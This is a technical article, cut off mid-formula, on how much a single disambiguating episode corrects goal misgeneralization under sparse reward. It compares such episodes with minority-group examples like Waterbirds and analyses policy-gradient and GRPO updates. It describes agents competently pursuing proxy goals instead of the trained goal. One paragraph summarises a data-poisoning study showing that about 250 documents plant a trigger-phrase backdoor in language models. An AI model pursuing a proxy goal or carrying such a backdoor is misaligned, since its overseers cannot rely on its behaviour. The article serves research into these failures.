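# How much one disambiguating episode teaches a reinforcement learning agent when reward is sparse

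## Proxy goals, disambiguating episodes and the comparison with minority groups

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Nobody shows it the right moves, so the method is useful where people can score a result but cannot specify how to reach it. However, two different goals may earn the same reward in nearly all of training, and the agent may learn the wrong one. The few episodes in which the two goals earn different rewards can correct this error. How much one such episode teaches depends on when the reward arrives and how the agent uses it.

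### A game with a coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a simple platform video game, in an example that later papers build on. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the attempt. In the training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the goals "go right" and "get the coin" lead to the same reward.

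An *episode* is one attempt at a level. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for a little less. A reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ just below 1. Langosco and colleagues set γ at 0.999, so a coin with a reward of 10, reached at step 200, adds 10 × 0.999^200, or about 8.2, to the return. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

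The reward in this game is *sparse*, meaning that it arrives at one step or not at all. After a successful run of 200 steps, the learner has one non-zero reward and 200 actions that might explain it. Working out which actions were responsible is called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small grid in which the agent's first move alone determines whether the episode ends in reward. The later moves make no difference, so a learner that credits them is making a mistake. Delay makes such mistakes more likely. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the signal from a late reward as "diluted over time", with only a weak effect on the early steps.

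Many current methods turn reward into learning through a quantity called the *advantage*. For an action a in a situation s it is

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s),

where q(s, a) is the expected return after taking that action and v(s) is the expected return from that situation under the policy as it stands. A positive advantage makes the action more probable next time and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to its size. Neither expectation is known exactly. Some methods train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate v; others compare several attempts at the same task with one another. In both cases the agent learns from a difference between what it got and what it, or its other attempts, would lead the learner to expect.

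### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues then tested the trained agent in levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralization*. In conditions unlike those of its training, the agent earns little reward because it keeps acting capably in a way that fits some other reward function. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead. The *true goal* is the reward function used in training, here reaching the coin, and the *proxy goal* is the one that the behaviour fits instead, here reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features than the true goal, or when it gives reward more often along the way.

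The word "goal" describes behaviour in this literature. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system that receives correct feedback and still competently pursues something else, without requiring that the system represent a goal internally or want anything. This shorthand has some experimental support. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of fixed colour and shape in small mazes, using over 100 different training sequences. An agent trained on red crosses could be pursuing red objects or crosses, and it gets the same reward either way. When given new pairs of objects, the agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach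 more often. The agents' choices were much more consistent than the training reward required.

An agent can misgeneralize even when its training contains information that separates the goals, as one of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it; shields protect it but give no reward. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and collecting shields is sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had distinguished the two goals, since it had received reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in 25-step episodes, so the reward did little to change that preference.

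### Levels that can separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define two classes of training level. V_true(π, θ) is the expected return of a policy π in a level θ under the true goal, and V_proxy(π, θ) is its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V_proxy in that level also maximizes V_true. It is *possibly C-distinguishing*, for a chosen constant C, if at least one policy that maximizes V_proxy has a V_true more than C below the highest achievable in that level. When C is zero, every level belongs to exactly one of the two classes.

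A CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end is non-distinguishing because training on it can never discourage going right. Moving the coin to the middle normally makes the level a possibly distinguishing one, and an episode played there is a *disambiguating episode*. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin would touch it at step 100, for a discounted return of about 9.0, while an agent heading for the right-hand end would jump over it and earn 0. The difference, about 9.0, is the episode's *reward gap*.

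Because of the word "possibly", the definition requires only that some policy optimal for the proxy does badly, and the policy in training may be a different one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes provide an example. A mouse searches a 13 by 13 grid for cheese, which is in the top-left corner in most training levels, so the proxy goal is to go to that corner. If a level has the cheese elsewhere and walls that completely block off the corner, no policy can reach the corner, so all policies tie for best under the proxy goal. One of them avoids the cheese, which is enough to make the level distinguishing, but another goes straight to the cheese and collects the full reward. Even when the corner is open, a mouse can visit it first and then fetch the cheese, losing only the reward discounted for the detour. Under the proxy goal, that policy is as good as one that stays in the corner and earns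 nothing.

Similarly, an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, as Langosco and colleagues point out. They estimated how often this happens by computing the rate for an invisible coin. In such an episode, an agent that was only going right still receives the full reward of 10.

Counting levels by appearance can also overstate how many are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place a wall on each square with probability 25%, which sometimes leaves the cheese out of reach. Every policy then earns zero, so the level can't tell policies apart even though the cheese is visibly away from the corner. They still count such levels as distinguishing in their measurements, and note that the effect is the same as if the true share of distinguishing levels were lower.

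When that share is small, high average reward is poor evidence that an agent has the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. In the core of their argument, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If 2% of levels are distinguishing, training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore stop at a policy with the wrong goal. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't cover how likely it is, which depends on which policies the network and training method tend to produce.

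### Waterbirds on land

Supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, has a similar and well-studied problem called *spurious correlation*, a misleading pattern that holds for most of the training examples but not all. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a picture set called Waterbirds to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same pictures, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

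A network that looked only at the background would thus get 95% of the training pictures right. The pictures it would get wrong belong to two *minority groups*, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The smaller group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 pictures. As with the proxy goal, a network can score well on average while relying on the shortcut, and networks trained in the ordinary way do score well overall and much worse on the rarest group.

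A coin in the middle of a level contradicts "the right-hand end means reward", just as an albatross in front of a bamboo forest contradicts "water means waterbird". Langosco and colleagues liken goal misgeneralization to the use of unreliable features in supervised learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare it to shortcut learning, but stress that the agent acquires a shortcut reward function.

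In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply Sagawa and colleagues' groups to language models that learn by reinforcement when to use tools. They trained on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code, and attached a meaningless tag to the factual questions only. With one tag, made to look like a reference to a web index, the rate of web searches on a separate set of mathematics problems was 40.1% when the tag was present and 0.9% when it was absent. The training reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not reduce it if the answer was still right. Adding tagged mathematics problems to the training set would supply minority examples in Sagawa and colleagues' sense, but would not necessarily create a difference in reward between searching and not searching.

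The weak point of the comparison is that the network and the agent get different feedback. The albatross picture is labeled "waterbird" whatever the network answers, so the training error always compares the answer with the correct one. In the level with the moved coin, the agent gets no such label. It gets a single reward for the whole attempt, which depends on what it did and may come hundreds of steps after the action that mattered.

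### Is 2% of episodes like 2% of examples?

By count alone, a training run in which 2% of episodes are disambiguating resembles a supervised training set with 2% minority examples, so a reader who knows the supervised results might apply them directly to reinforcement learning. The 2% figure is realistic. It is the smallest non-zero share of levels with a randomly placed coin that Langosco and colleagues tried, which comes to 2,000 levels in their training sets of 100,000. In the supervised waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the examples.

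The answer matters more as episodes get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that when models use tools and act over many turns, an episode lasts 10 to more than 100 turns and often contains 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The reward typically comes once, at the end, and common methods give every token in the episode the same advantage. If an episode fails because of one wrong tool call at the third turn, these methods penalize the dozens of sound actions after it as much as the call itself.

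The comparison with minority groups could fail in several ways. An episode may produce no reward gap, because the agent picks up the coin by accident or because pursuing the wrong goal happens to earn as much reward as pursuing the right one. Even when a gap exists, the learner may not sample it. If it compares only attempts at the same level, and the agent ran past the coin in all of them, every return is zero and the learner has no evidence that running past was a mistake. And where the returns do differ, the learner may spread credit over every jump and step of the run instead of assigning it to the moment when the agent passed the coin.

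## What one minority-group example contributes in supervised learning

A network that classifies pictures gives each possible label a score, called a *logit*. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and training reduces an error called *cross-entropy*, which is −log p_y when the right label is y. In terms of the scores, the error is

L = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j),

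and its derivatives are

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for each wrong label k.

Training changes the weights to lower the error, so each example raises the score of the right label with strength 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gave that label. It also lowers the score of each wrong label in proportion to the probability the network gave it. The upward push is strongest, up to a limit of 1, when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives "landbird" a probability of 98% for the albatross in front of a bamboo forest, the picture raises the "waterbird" score with strength 0.98. If it correctly labels a waterbird on the sea with 98% confidence, the strength is only 0.02.

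The minority-group picture appears with the same label in every *epoch*, or pass through the training set, so it can supply 100 corrections to the network in 100 epochs. The correction is recalculated each time and shrinks only as the network learns to label the picture correctly.

### How the push changes during training

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) lists the group sizes in Waterbirds as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, which makes 4,555 majority pictures and 240 minority ones. If a network uses only the background and gives the matching label a probability c, each majority picture strengthens its reliance on the background with a push of 1 − c, and each minority picture weakens it with a push of c. At the start, when c is 0.5, the pushes total about 2,278 against 120, so the network learns the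 shortcut quickly. The two totals balance when 4,555(1 − c) = 240c, at c = 0.95, where one minority picture offsets 19 majority ones.

The minority pictures have limited the network's confidence in the shortcut without removing it, but they still affect how it uses everything else in the image. All the pictures train the network to use the bird itself, while the incidental details of a single photograph, such as an oddly placed branch, are reinforced only by that photograph. The network can therefore reduce its remaining error by learning about birds or by memorizing photographs.

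The size of the training steps, called the *learning rate*, also affects how much a minority example contributes. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, argue that large steps make the scores grow fast, so the network becomes very confident while still relying on the shortcut. In the two-label case above, a minority picture pushes e^g times as hard as a majority one, where g is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 3 gives a ratio of 20, and a gap of 6 gives 403. Since no single push can exceed 1, nearly all of this increase comes from the majority pictures' pushes shrinking toward zero. On coloured digits where colour predicted the label in 97.5% of the training set, networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1 moved from colour to shape. Networks trained at 0.001 were pushed much less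 toward shape and could memorize the exceptions. Across several datasets, accuracy on balanced test data rose with the peak share of the error that came from minority examples during training. This is a correlation, but it fits the proposed mechanism well.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives how fast each example's *margin* (the right answer's lead over the wrong one) grows in a simplified model of training. Growth always slows for majority examples, but for a minority example it can speed up or slow down, depending on how strongly the shortcut and the real feature appear in that example.

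### Large networks and memorized pictures

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that a larger network could learn less from the same minority examples. They varied model size on two image datasets. For Waterbirds, they passed the pictures through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained a small image network and made its layers up to 96 times wider. The CelebA label is blond or not blond, the misleading feature is gender, and blond men are the rarest group. In both cases they *upweighted* the minority, multiplying each example's error so that every group counted equally in total. In Waterbirds, this gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of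 a landbird on land.

Average accuracy improved with model size, but *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the model classifies worst, fell. On CelebA, it was 74.4% for the narrowest network and below 40% for networks wide enough to fit every training picture. On Waterbirds, it peaked at 73.4% with 90 random combinations, and models that fitted the whole training set reached 57.6% at best. These large models classified every minority training picture correctly but often misclassified new pictures from the same groups. Without upweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds.

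To test which properties of the data mattered, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training points with two sets of noisy features: core features, which indicated the true label, and spurious features, which indicated a misleading attribute. They varied the majority's share of the data and the *spurious-core information ratio*, the noise variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious features. With 90% of points in the majority and a ratio of 100, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. With equal groups, large models did better than small ones. Small models did better only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features.

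Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training large models favours solutions that memorize as few points as possible. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize the minority points, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer for them. A model that uses the real features has to memorize every point where those features are too noisy, whichever group it belongs to. In the simulation, 300 of the 3,000 training points were in the minority. If the real features were too noisy in, say, a fifth of all cases, a model using them would have to memorize 600 points, so the shortcut would require less memorization. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. The amount of memorization the shortcut requires grows with the number of minority points, while the amount the real feature requires grows with the size of the whole training set.

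Later work found signs of memorization in ordinary networks, though the evidence is less clear. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard 50-layer image network on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the two minority groups was 12 to 13 percentage points higher on training pictures than on new ones, compared with a gap of less than 1.5 points for the majority groups. Switching off up to three of its channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on the minority groups and by about 2 at most on the majority groups. But the network classified only 48% of landbirds on water correctly even in training, so it had failed to memorize many of them.

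When Kumar blurred the training pictures, a fully trained network changed its answers for about 70% of minority pictures, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar takes this as a sign of memorization. However, blurring removes a bird's fine detail but leaves the background colour, so a network that had properly recognized an albatross in a forest might also change its answer.

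### Discarding the majority

Sagawa and colleagues then discarded majority pictures at random until every group was as small as the smallest. This left 3.4% of CelebA and under 5% of Waterbirds, or 56 pictures per group in Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained this way reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best upweighted model, with about the same average accuracy. After this subsampling, larger models were better for the worst group too.

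In the simulated example, discarding 2,400 majority points leaves 300 majority and 300 minority points. A model that uses the shortcut must still memorize 300 points, but one that uses the real features now has to memorize only a fifth of the 600, or 120. The minority examples are the same as before, but using the real features now requires less memorization.

Upweighting has little effect once the network has memorized the minority examples. It multiplies the gradient from a waterbird on land by 62, but that gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. After memorization, 1 − p is so close to zero that the weighted gradient is still tiny. With enough training, unregularized logistic regression on perfectly separable data converges to the same classifier with or without the weights. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, upweighting became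 useful again with strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters that stops the model from fitting every example.

Repeating minority examples can also help when training stops earlier. When Kumar retrained a pretrained 50-layer network on Waterbirds, drawing pictures from all four groups equally often, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 85.8%. This was a single run, but it suggests that repetition can work in a large network, even though under the theory it has no effect in the long run.

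### Repair with a small balanced set

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to detect birds. According to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), ordinary training usually produces adequate internal features for all groups, and the network relies too much on the shortcut largely because of how its last layer combines them. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on data held back from the original training. If this data has equal numbers of examples from each group, the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

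Some studies had reported gains from retraining even when the held-back data was as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using two image and two text datasets. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, holding the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when its data was better balanced than the first-stage data. Several methods that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

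*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that also needs no group labels. When a shortcut is strong, a minority example lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own. The method uses this to split each class into two parts, then computes a new class average that weights both parts equally, so a few minority examples influence it as much as all the majority examples of that class. It then trains a simple transformation that moves every example toward this average, and retrains the classifier. Worst-group accuracy improved by about 20 percentage points on average over ordinary training.

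Because the last layer is small, it often can't fit all its training data, and weighting works again. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate how much weight a rare class needs in this situation. Let π be its share of the examples and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. In their model, with squared error and idealized bell-curve data, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

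ρ = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the weight ρ that makes the errors equal is 7, whereas balancing the classes would give 4. The formula holds only if δ, the number of features per example, is less than 2π, twice the rare class's share of the data. This means the number of rare-class examples must be more than half the number of features. With 500 features, the rare class needs more than 250 examples, or no finite weight makes the errors equal.

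### Count or fraction

This threshold is a number of minority-group examples, while the experiments with discarded data suggest that their fraction of the training data matters. Both can matter, and much depends on whether training on the rest of the data pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Having more rare examples helps rule out accidental patterns. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is equally likely to take either value. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n), which halves with each additional example, from 1 for a single example to 1 in 512 for ten. The background in Waterbirds is different because it does predict the label in 95% of the training pictures, so it remains useful despite ten exceptions.

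The number of examples also mattered more than their share of the data in a large experiment on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents a model needs to learn an unusual response to a rare phrase. About 250 were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Dilution probably had so little effect because the other text did not contain the phrase, so it did not teach the model a different response to it. Packing many of these documents into the same training step made each one less effective, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates.

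In image classification, by contrast, a minority example competes with thousands of majority examples that fit the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study this competition in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, using a small two-layer network whose input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and the third agrees with the label except in a minority of cases. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the third number first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the real rule. If the minority's share shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy on the minority tends to zero by the end of the training period they study, even though the number of minority examples can grow without limit. The real rule here is noiseless but more complicated than the shortcut, a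 case that Sagawa and colleagues had left open.

The proof assumes that every training step uses fresh examples, so the network never sees the same minority example twice. It also requires the minority's share of the data to shrink toward zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut. The effect of the share also varies in practice. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) raised the share of misleading training data for language models from 10% to 90%, and performance often but not always got worse.

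So even in supervised learning, how much a model learns from 2% of its examples varies. The same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land have little effect alongside 4,555 majority pictures in a large network, and much more alongside 112.

### What an episode would have to supply

To match one of those pictures, an episode with the coin in the middle of the level would need to provide the right action as a target when the agent reaches the coin. It would also need to produce a large update when the agent is confidently wrong, but in reinforcement learning the update depends on the advantage, which can be zero. Finally, the episode would need to be repeated until the agent got it right. A level can be repeated, but the agent plays it anew each time and may make the same mistake.

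Confidence in the wrong answer therefore strengthens the correction from a labelled picture, but gives an agent fewer rewards to learn from. If a network gives the right label a probability of 1%, the correction is at 99% of its maximum strength. An agent with a 1% chance of taking the coin gets no reward in about 99 attempts out of 100.

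## When a disambiguating episode produces a reward difference

A level with the coin in the middle can correct an agent only if running past the coin earns less than taking it and the agent takes the coin in some of its attempts. Without those attempts, the agent never observes the higher reward.

### The share of episodes times the reward gap

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, the limit on a proxy policy's average loss is α, the share of distinguishing levels, because the proof allows for a loss of the full return of 1 on every such level. Keeping the actual returns in the same steps gives

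average loss = α × Δ,

where Δ is the average reward gap on the distinguishing levels. A proxy policy can therefore pass as nearly optimal whenever α × Δ is no larger than the shortfall at which training may stop, even if α alone is much larger.

Suppose 2% of levels are distinguishing, with an average gap of 0.1. The proxy policy loses 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 on average, the same as if 0.2% of levels were distinguishing with a gap of 1. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the agent loses as much reward on 2,000 levels with an average gap of 0.1 as it would on 200 levels with a gap of 1.

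A policy that follows a proxy can lose far more reward after training than during it if the proxy and the goal are farther apart. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, the cheese appeared at a random spot within a region around the upper right corner, so it was often not in the corner itself. The agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, plausibly because an agent heading for the corner of a small region ends up close to the cheese and loses little time. If the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, an agent with the same habit can miss the reward entirely.

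### How the gap becomes small

Accidental pickups are one reason the reward difference can be smaller than the coin's value. Suppose a coin in the middle is worth 9, and an agent heading for the right-hand end would touch it in 30% of attempts. Ignoring coins then reduces the agent's average reward by 6.3 instead of 9. The accidental rewards also reinforce the wrong behaviour, because the update doesn't distinguish accidental pickups from deliberate ones.

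In other levels, pursuing the proxy goal only delays the reward. A mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the discount factor is 0.999, so its return for arriving at step d is 0.999^(d−1). A mouse that goes straight to cheese 10 steps away earns 0.991. One that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese at step 30 earns 0.971, a gap of 0.02. A mouse that stays in the corner earns nothing, which makes the gap about 50 times as large. Episodes last at most 128 steps, so even the slowest successful mouse earns 0.88, and delay alone can reduce the return by at most 0.12.

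Their Keys and Chests game has a similar weakness. The agent needs a key to open each chest and gets a reward of 1 per chest, but nothing for keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the disambiguating ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting the surplus. If this delays every chest by 40 steps, the agent loses about 4% of its return (1 − 0.999^40). It loses nothing if the surplus keys are on the shortest route, and it loses a chest's full reward only if the detour leaves no time to open it.

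A stronger discount would widen these gaps. With a factor of 0.99, the same 40-step delay reduces the reward by 33%. Language models that act over many steps often have no discount. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward for such tasks as a single 1 or 0 at the end, regardless of the number of steps. A model that takes an unnecessary detour and still succeeds gets the full reward, so the gap is zero.

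### The chance of trying the true goal

Even a large reward difference has no effect on an agent that never takes the coin. We can see how the size of the correction depends on the agent's behaviour by reducing the level to one decision. The agent either takes the coin, with probability p, and gets a reward of Δ, or runs past it and gets 0. A softmax turns the scores of the two actions into probabilities, as in the picture classifier.

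Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general formula for this case. Training raises the score of an action a with an average strength of

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Here r̄ is pΔ, so the push toward the coin is

p × (Δ − pΔ) = p(1 − p)Δ.

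A label would push with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the agent takes the coin. If p is 1% and the reward gap is 1, the label pushes with a strength of 0.99 and the reward with an average strength of 0.0099, which is 100 times weaker. If the gap is 0.1, the reward's push is 1,000 times weaker than the label's.

| Chance of taking the coin | Push from a label | Average push from reward, gap of 1 | Average push from reward, gap of 0.1 |
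|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.00099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.0090 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.0090 |

The extra factor p comes from sampling. The simplest method multiplies each attempt's update by its reward, so an attempt that takes the coin produces an update of strength (1 − p)Δ. When the gap Δ is 1, this update is as strong as one from a label, but only one attempt in 100 takes the coin, and the other 99 produce no update.

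A critic changes which attempts update the policy. If it has learned from ordinary levels to predict the full reward, and the agent runs past the coin and gets nothing, the advantage is −Δ, so the failure produces an update. But lowering the score of an action that already has a probability of 99% hardly changes the policy, and the update toward the coin is only pΔ. As long as the critic's prediction doesn't depend on the chosen action, the average update over successes and failures is still p(1 − p)Δ.

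Wang and colleagues derive a related result for any number of actions. On average, the squared size of the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the scores is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This average is 0.5 for two equally likely actions and about 0.02 when one action has a probability of 99%. Confident policies therefore tend to get small updates, even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues' method enlarges the updates at confident steps, which strengthens both the penalty for confident mistakes and the reinforcement of confident correct actions. It doesn't help an agent discover an action it never tries.

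The 100-fold disadvantage applies only at the start, because the push from the reward grows as the agent takes the coin more often. If the agent follows the average push in small steps, raising its probability of taking the coin from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many updates with a reward gap of 1 as with labels. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 130 times as many. A gap of 0.1 multiplies both figures by ten.

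### Plateaus and interference

Mei and colleagues show how much the starting policy can matter. Their example has three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially gives the worst action a probability of 94%. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. Both runs use exact gradients, so unlucky sampling doesn't cause the delay.

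In the slow run, the second-best action acts like a proxy goal, earning nearly the full reward. The average reward starts at 0.149, so the initial push is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038 for the second-best. The policy therefore comes to favor the second-best action first. By then the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action's advantage has fallen to about 0.1. Its probability has also dropped, and together these make the push toward it weak.

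Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradients eventually lead to the best policy, but in some environments with many states the time required grows exponentially or faster, according to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023). Entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the policy random, speeds up convergence but changes the policy to which training converges. Mei and colleagues also note that it doesn't direct exploration toward what the agent is uncertain about.

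Learning in one situation can also undo learning in another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies a policy that chooses between two actions in two situations, each with a different right answer. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a shared one that favours the same action in both. Suppose it chooses correctly 50% of the time in the first situation and 1% of the time in the second. By the paper's equations, training on rewards makes the 1% fall at a rate of 0.0023 per unit of training time, because the first situation dominates the shared parameter. Training on labels instead makes it rise at 0.015.

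The policy then has to master the first situation before it can make progress on the second, and by then it is even less likely to choose correctly in the second. Schaul and colleagues call the resulting standstill a plateau. It arises from the factor p combined with shared parameters. In versions of the problem with eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

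The agent also uses most of the same network on ordinary CoinRun levels and on levels with the coin moved. Early in training, the ordinary levels reinforce moving right and may strengthen that habit on all levels. This effect should fade once the agent completes the ordinary levels reliably, since taking the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward there. But the agent still rarely takes a coin in the middle of a level, so it has little chance to learn from doing so.

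Schaul and colleagues show that mixing in 10% random actions removes the condition that causes the plateaus, because the agent then sometimes tries the right action however unlikely its own policy makes it. In the two-action coin example, this raises the rate of taking the coin from 1% to 5.9% and strengthens the push by the same factor, about six. The gain may be smaller in a real level, because touching the coin can require a series of jumps that random actions rarely produce.

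More recent experiments with language models show similar effects. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, which it almost never solved, with training it on the same problems plus 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The mixture helped at first, but progress on the hard problems then levelled off below what training on them alone achieved. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem stalled learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still needed many more steps to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that training concentrates on problems the model can already solve, which can hinder its progress on others.

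These models failed because the problems were too hard for them, whereas an agent that runs past a coin could easily take it. But the update depends only on how often the rewarded behaviour occurs, so both cases have the same difficulty. Qu and colleagues began some attempts with the opening of a human-written solution, which made success likely enough for the reward to reinforce it. The model then improved on the original problems without the hint. A comparable remedy for the coin might be to start the agent beside it in some attempts.

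### Comparing attempts within a group

Many language models learn to reason through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without a critic. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, and the method computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If all the rewards are equal, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update vanishes. Reward therefore produces no update from a group of eight attempts if all eight run past the coin or all eight take it.

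For success-or-failure rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group *silent* if its attempts all succeed or all fail. With a success probability p and G attempts, the chance of a silent group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.01 and G = 8 this is 92.3%, so only 7.7% of groups contain both a success and a failure. Groups of 64 raise that share to 47% but require eight times as many attempts per task. With either group size, the model needs about 100 attempts for each success.

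Groups with no reward difference are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each, to estimate how common they are. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would have no reward difference, and 17% of groups of 64. About 4% of the problems had no successful attempt and 7% had no failed one.

When a group does contain a contrast, Bay and Yearick show that the update on that task is exactly

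√(k(G − k))/G × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures),

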